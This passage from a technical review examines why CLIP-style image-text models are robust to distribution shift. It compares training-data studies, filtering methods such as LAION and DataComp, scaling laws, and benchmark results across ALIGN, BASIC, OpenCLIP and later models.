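| All six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 58.6% | 67.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% |

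Pruning the training data against all six test sets lowered accuracy by about 6 points on ImageNet-Sketch, 5 on ImageNet-R and very little elsewhere. The model trained on data pruned against ImageNet-Sketch kept most of CLIP's lead on that set. It scored 44.8%, while an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 14%.

The pruned training set still contains sketches, so that result isn't evidence that CLIP can recognise sketches without having trained on them. If a test image is a sketch of a dog, the pruning removes the most similar pictures, which are mostly other sketches of dogs, and leaves sketches of cats and chairs. A model can still learn from those what sketches look like.

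In a follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) set out to remove all renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified textures, from LAION. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of these to train classifiers to sort the rest. They made the classifiers strict, so that about 98% of the images accepted as natural really were. The resulting dataset, LAION-Natural, contains 57 million images, nearly all of them photographs.

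A CLIP model trained on LAION-Natural, which lacks both renditions and ambiguous images, averaged 17.8% on seven test sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A model trained on 57 million random LAION images averaged 39.6%. Several of the test sets had contained pictures in the wrong style, which the researchers removed before testing. This comparison alone doesn't show whether the lack of renditions or the lack of ambiguous images lowered the first model's score. But when the researchers replaced 13 million of LAION-Natural's photographs with clear renditions, the average on renditions rose to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs fell by less than one percentage point.

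The two studies are compatible because they removed different kinds of images. When Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues applied their classifiers to the heavily pruned training set from 2023, they found that at least 6.4% of its images, more than 11 million, were still renditions. General exposure to sketches and paintings therefore explains much of CLIP's accuracy on them, while close matches to particular test images explain only a little. Training on photographs also improves accuracy on renditions slightly, but far less per image than training on renditions does.

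This explanation doesn't cover shifts from one kind of photograph to another. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. The 2023 study also found no significant difference in how closely LAION and ImageNet match those three test sets. Something about web photographs seems to help on these test sets, but neither study identifies what it is.

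### Can architecture outweigh data?

More recently, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) challenged the data explanation in *CLIMP*. They replaced both of CLIP's transformer encoders with Mamba networks, which process an image or text in sequence and keep a running summary of what came before. They trained this model on 12 million image-text pairs and reported that it beat a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a set 167 times larger. They suggest from this result that architecture can matter more for robustness than the amount of data.

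The claim rests on one test set, ImageNet-O, which is not one of the five usual sets. The two versions of their model scored 49.8% and 48.1% on it, while the LAION-2B model scored 42.3%. ImageNet-O is meant to test whether a classifier notices objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes, so top-1 accuracy on it is hard to interpret.

On test sets other than ImageNet-O, the results favour data over architecture as the explanation. The Mamba model that did best on ImageNet-O scored 46.6% on ImageNet-R and 27.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder, which is about the same size, scored 77.8% and 48.5% in tests by Wang, Jia and colleagues. Among the models that Shabtay and colleagues trained on the same 12 million pairs, a transformer did best on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and its average without ImageNet-O was within half a point of that Mamba model's. All of these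 models' image encoders also started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they differ from the LAION-2B model in more than architecture and quantity of data. Architecture may well matter somewhat, but this is weak evidence that it matters more than data.

### Shifts on which CLIP has little or no advantage

If CLIP's robustness depends on its training data, it should largely disappear on images that are rare on the web. Such images include MNIST's handwritten digits, on which CLIP scores poorly, and digitally altered photographs. Wang, Jia and colleagues compared CLIP with ordinary ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and artificial fog, and on Stylized ImageNet, which gives photographs the texture of paintings. They also made a test set by writing the name of a wrong class in several places on each validation image.

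| Test set | Supervised ResNet-50 | CLIP, ResNet-50 encoder |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1% | 60.5% |
| ImageNet-C, average | 39.2% | 26.7% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 20.2% | 12.7% |
| ImageNet with wrong class names written on the images | 68.7% | 22.6% |

CLIP does better than the supervised network on ImageNet-R, despite its lower ImageNet accuracy. On corrupted images, its effective robustness is comparable to that of ordinary classifiers, so it does about as well as its ImageNet accuracy predicts. It does far worse than the supervised network when a wrong class name is written on the image. CLIP chose the written class for 40% of these images, compared with 0.03% for the supervised network, because it had learned to read from web pictures.

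In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature site iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they paired a background on which a LAION-trained CLIP model did well with one on which it did badly. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. CLIP models with other encoders and training data also did worse on the harder backgrounds.

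| Model | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 86.4% | 73.1% | 13.2 |
| Supervised ResNet-101 | 81.8% | 68.2% | 13.6 |

Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these background cues. Their experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because they chose the backgrounds using a CLIP model's errors. ImageNet-A has the reverse problem, since its images were selected using an ImageNet model's errors. OpenAI's best CLIP model also loses about as much accuracy as the supervised ResNet-101, which has similar ImageNet accuracy. It is safer to conclude that CLIP relies on backgrounds too, and that its large advantage on other shifts doesn't carry over to this one.

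CLIP's accuracy also depended on background in Waterbirds, a 2019 dataset whose images were not selected by CLIP's errors. The dataset shows land birds and water birds against both land and water backgrounds. OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds over water but 70.1% over land, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022). By contrast, *From What to How* (2025), which traces CLIP's predictions to components inside the network, reports that CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to misleading visual cues, though worse with ambiguous class names and with text in images. Its test cases included 50 misleading cues already known from existing datasets. Which model looks more robust may depend largely on which model's weaknesses the test includes.

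Wang, Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by creating the misleading cue artificially. They built a training set of nine classes in which 80% of each class's images had the same background colour, and fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models on it, either with CLIP's own loss or as ordinary classifiers. When the colours no longer matched the classes, the models fine-tuned with CLIP's loss did no better than the ordinary classifiers, even if their training captions had named the background colour.

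## ALIGN, OpenCLIP, LAION and the models that followed

OpenAI released CLIP's weights but kept WebImageText private, so other groups needed their own image-text pairs to repeat the result. Google published its version, ALIGN, in February 2021, a month after OpenAI announced CLIP.

### ALIGN and BASIC

*Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes ALIGN, a model trained on 1.8 billion web images and their alt-text, the short description a web page supplies in case a picture doesn't load. For CLIP, OpenAI had searched for pairs matching 500,000 queries, but Google used no such list and filtered lightly. It dropped pornographic and very small images, as well as alt-text that was shared by more than ten images, contained very rare words, or was shorter than three words or longer than 20. It also removed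 near-duplicates of the test images.

ALIGN uses different encoders from CLIP but learns by the same kind of image-text matching, and Google tested it with OpenAI's prompts. It scored 76.4% on ImageNet, against CLIP's 76.2%. The two models tied on ImageNetV2, while ALIGN was 3.3 points better on ImageNet-R and 1.4 points worse on ImageNet-A. This is probably the cleanest replication of CLIP, since Google used neither OpenAI's data nor its models. The result also suggests that OpenAI's query list, which covered the names of ImageNet's classes, was not essential, although ALIGN had more than four times as many training pairs.

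Lightly filtered data produces a worse model than the same amount of carefully cleaned data, but using more of it can make up the difference. Jia and colleagues trained a smaller model on 3 million of their noisy pairs and compared it with one trained on Conceptual Captions, a carefully cleaned set of the same size. They tested the image encoders by giving each ImageNet validation image the label of the most similar training image. The model trained on cleaned data scored 48.7% and the one trained on noisy data 41.3%, but training on 12 million noisy pairs raised the score to 51.4%. Adding data helped less at larger scales. A model of the same size reached 68.8% with a tenth of ALIGN's data and 69.3% with all of it.

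Google then increased the data, the model and the batch size together. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, trained BASIC, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 6.6 billion pairs and reached 85.7% on ImageNet. Its average over the five shifted test sets was 84.1%, compared with 73.7% for CLIP. (The paper's own average of 84.3% includes ImageNet.)

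BASIC's results don't isolate the effect of scale, because about 5 billion of its training pairs came from JFT, Google's private collection of labelled images. Pham and colleagues turned each image's class labels into a caption by joining them with "and". They had first trained the image encoder as an ordinary classifier on those labels. Other researchers found a matching JFT class for 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. BASIC was therefore trained without ImageNet's own labels, but with billions of labels from classes that cover nearly all of ImageNet's.

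BASIC recognised only 40.3% of MNIST's handwritten digits, less than half of CLIP's score. Pham and colleagues point out that JFT, which BASIC was trained on, contains very few pictures of digits.

Increasing the batch size from 4,096 to 32,768 raised a medium-sized model's ImageNet accuracy from 64.8% to 70.1%, with the number of training examples held constant. A larger batch gives the model more wrong captions to reject for each image, which makes the matching task harder.

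### How LAION used CLIP to build a public dataset

Google released neither dataset, so researchers elsewhere still had nothing comparable to train on. LAION, a volunteer-run research organisation, then released LAION-400M and later LAION-5B. According to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), LAION took images and alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed very short texts and very small files. It then used OpenAI's smallest vision transformer version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, to compute the cosine similarity between image and text for every English pair, and discarded pairs below 0.28. For pairs in other languages, it used a multilingual CLIP and a threshold of 0.26.

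This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion. Of these, 2.32 billion have English text and are known as LAION-2B. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of this kind of filtering, reports a slightly stricter threshold of 0.3 for LAION-400M.

LAION is public, but CLIP, which was trained on private data, helped select its pairs. If CLIP had learned little about some subject or style of picture, it would tend to give correct pairs of that kind a low similarity, and the filter would remove them. Models trained on LAION may inherit these gaps. They are also weaker evidence than ALIGN that CLIP's result doesn't depend on WebImageText, because what CLIP learned from that data influenced which pairs were kept. They can still be more accurate than the filter. The ViT-B/32 model scores about 63% on ImageNet, and a larger model trained on the pairs it selected reached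 78%.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after researchers at Stanford found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

### OpenCLIP and its scaling laws

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) carried out the most systematic replication in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. They used OpenCLIP, the open-source training code, to train models with OpenAI's architectures on subsets of LAION, and largely copied OpenAI's training recipe. When trained on about 400 million pairs with 13 billion samples processed, as OpenAI's models were, the LAION models came close to OpenAI's ImageNet accuracy, but the shortfall grew with model size, from 0.4 points for ViT-B/32 to 1.3 for ViT-B/16 and 2.8 for ViT-L/14.

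More data and longer training closed most of that gap. A ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B for 34 billion samples scored 75.2%, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 75.5% at the same resolution of 224 pixels. CLIP's 76.2% was at 336 pixels. The result can be repeated with public data, but that took nearly six times as many pairs and more than twice as much training as OpenAI used.

These experiments also separate the effect of dataset size from that of training length, which OpenAI's comparison of its small and full datasets had not done. Cherti and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 models on three sizes of LAION, each for 34 billion samples. Accuracy was 64.8% with 80 million pairs, 73.9% with 400 million and 75.2% with 2.3 billion. More pairs helped, though the last increase added only 1.3 points. Small models needed long training to benefit from more data. A ViT-B/32 did slightly worse on LAION-2B than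 on LAION-400M after 13 billion samples, but 2.4 points better after 34 billion.

To describe how accuracy grows with compute, Cherti and colleagues fitted a power law:

E = β · C^α

Here E is the error rate, C is the total training compute, and β and α are fitted constants. The researchers grouped the models by compute, took the best one in each group and fitted a straight line with slope α to those models on logarithmic axes. A more negative α means error falls faster as compute grows.

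| Test | α, OpenAI's models | α, LAION models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Five shifted test sets, average | −0.24 | −0.13 |
| Finding images from captions, MS-COCO | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Finding images from captions, Flickr30K | −0.10 | −0.19 |

With these slopes, ten times the compute would cut ImageNet error by about 31% for OpenAI's models and 22% for the LAION models. On the shifted sets, the cuts would be about 42% and 26%. The LAION models would improve more on the two retrieval tests, in which the model has to find the picture that matches a caption.

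Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data caused the difference. OpenAI's collection procedure may have produced pictures closer to ImageNet's, while LAION's filter, which keeps well-matched captions, may favour retrieval. They did not test either idea. They did check batch size, which differed from OpenAI's, and found that it changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

The slopes for OpenAI's models are uncertain because the main fit uses only three of them. OpenAI's older ResNet versions of CLIP show the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. The LAION fit predicted a score of 79.1% for a ViT-g/14 trained on 34 billion samples, close to the 78.5% that such a model later achieved.

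Copies of test images in the training data don't seem to explain the LAION models' scores. A simple check found possible copies of 5.2% of ImageNet-Sketch's images and 3.8% of ImageNet-R's in LAION-400M. Removing those images from the test sets changed ViT-H/14's accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

### What better filtering gained

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a competition to improve CLIP by changing only the training data. The organisers collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, removed near-duplicates of test images, and asked participants to choose which pairs to keep. The architecture, training code and number of samples processed stay fixed, so a team that keeps a quarter of the pairs makes four passes through them. The organisers score each model on 38 tests. Smaller versions exist for teams with less computing power, and the smallest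 takes about four hours on a single GPU.

The organisers' best filter kept 1.4 billion pairs, now called DataComp-1B. The models below all have a ViT-L/14 encoder and processed about 13 billion samples.

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WebImageText | 400 million | 75.5% |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 73.1% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 79.2% |

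Filtering added 6.9 points over training on the whole pool, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's by 3.7 points at equal size and compute. It also beat the much larger ViT-g/14, which was trained on LAION-2B with about nine times the compute. This is strong evidence that data selection can substitute for scale.

Some of the gain may be specific to ImageNet, however. DataComp-1B combines two filters. One keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, so this dataset depends on OpenAI's model too. The other keeps pictures that resemble ImageNet's training images. This second filter doesn't use ImageNet's labels, but it steers the training data towards the benchmark.

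In a smaller version of the competition, Gadre and colleagues tested the ImageNet-like filter alone. It beat LAION-style filtering on ImageNet, 57.2% to 55.3%, but lost on the average of all the tests, 47.6% to 50.1%, so a higher ImageNet score can come with worse performance elsewhere. This result doesn't apply directly to the combined filter, which also selects for matching captions, but it is a good reason to compare datasets on more than ImageNet.

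### How far later models have passed CLIP

The table lists zero-shot scores for the main models so far. Parameter counts include both encoders, and resolution is the width of the input image in pixels. A dash means the score is not part of this comparison.

| Model | Year | Training pairs | Parameters | Resolution | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
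| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 2021 | 0.4 billion | 0.4 billion | 336 | 76.2% | 70.1% | 88.9% | 60.2% | 72.3% | 77.2% |
| ALIGN | 2021 | 1.8 billion | 0.8 billion | 289 | 76.4% | 70.1% | 92.2% | 64.8% | 72.2% | 75.8% |
| BASIC | 2021 | 6.6 billion | 3 billion | 224 | 85.7% | 80.6% | 95.7% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 85.6% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.4 billion | 224 | 75.2% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 63.3% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
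| OpenCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 1 billion | 224 | 78.0% | 70.8% | 89.3% | 66.6% | 69.7% | 59.2% |
| DataComp-1B, ViT-L/14 | 2023 | 1.4 billion | 0.4 billion | 224 | 79.2% | – | – | – | – | – |

OpenCLIP scores notably lower than CLIP on ImageNet-A, and its lower resolution probably explains only part of the gap. Cherti and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and their own LAION-trained version on ImageNet at 224 pixels. The two models then had similar ImageNet accuracy, 87.9% and 87.3%, but scored 71.8% and 59.9% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION model was 2.2 points ahead. Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can therefore differ considerably under distribution shift, and which one does better depends on the shift.

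Scores at the top of the ImageNet ranking are now close together. Google's CoCa, also trained on JFT, reached 86.1% in 2022. SigLIP 2 from Google and Perception Encoder from Meta, both released in 2025, score about 85%. Meta's MetaCLIP 2, released the same year and trained on captions in many languages, scores about 81%. The best of these models are roughly nine or ten points above CLIP and within about a point of BASIC. A one-point difference is weak evidence that one model is better, since changing the prompts alone can shift a score by more than that, and some of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

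ImageNet-R has also become less useful for separating strong models. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared four ViT-L/14 models trained on different web data. For ImageNet-R, they report the relative loss of accuracy, which is the drop from the model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, divided by that accuracy. For example, a model that fell from 95% to 89% would lose 6.3%. They also measured how many correct answers each model lost under ImageNet-C's strongest corruptions.

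| Model | Training pairs | Relative loss on ImageNet-R | Correct answers lost under the strongest corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 0.4 billion | 9.5% | 51.6% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 8.3% | 45.5% |
| Apple's DFN-2B | 2 billion | 9.0% | 41.6% |
| EVA02 | 2 billion | 6.3% | 29.6% |

The models differ by only about three points on ImageNet-R but by 22 under heavy corruption. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that robustness to artistic styles is largely independent of the training data. That seems too strong, because all four models learned from hundreds of millions of web images, which probably include many drawings and paintings. A model in the same study trained only on ImageNet lost 35.2%. It is safer to conclude that large web collections already contain enough renditions for this test.

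EVA02's lead is also hard to attribute to its data. EVA02 uses a modified vision transformer, although Zimmerli and colleagues call the four architectures identical. Its image encoder had a separate round of training before it learned from captions.

Across all 36 models in the study, model size mattered more than the amount of training data. In a joint fit to six kinds of altered image, ten times as many parameters was associated with about 12.5 points fewer lost answers, and ten times as much training data with only 0.5 points fewer. The models differ in many other ways, so these figures are a rough guide at best. The most robust model overall was DINOv2, which learned from 142 million selected images without captions, though it needs a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. The largest versions of SigLIP and SigLIP 2 were almost as robust without such a classifier.

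Corrupted images remain difficult for smaller CLIP models, even with recent techniques. In 2026, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP* compared more than 20 methods that adjust a model's weights or predictions using unlabelled test images. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the best method raised average accuracy on four of the shifted sets (all but ObjectNet) from 57.2% to 63.0%. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, the best result was 30.9%, up from 25.5%.
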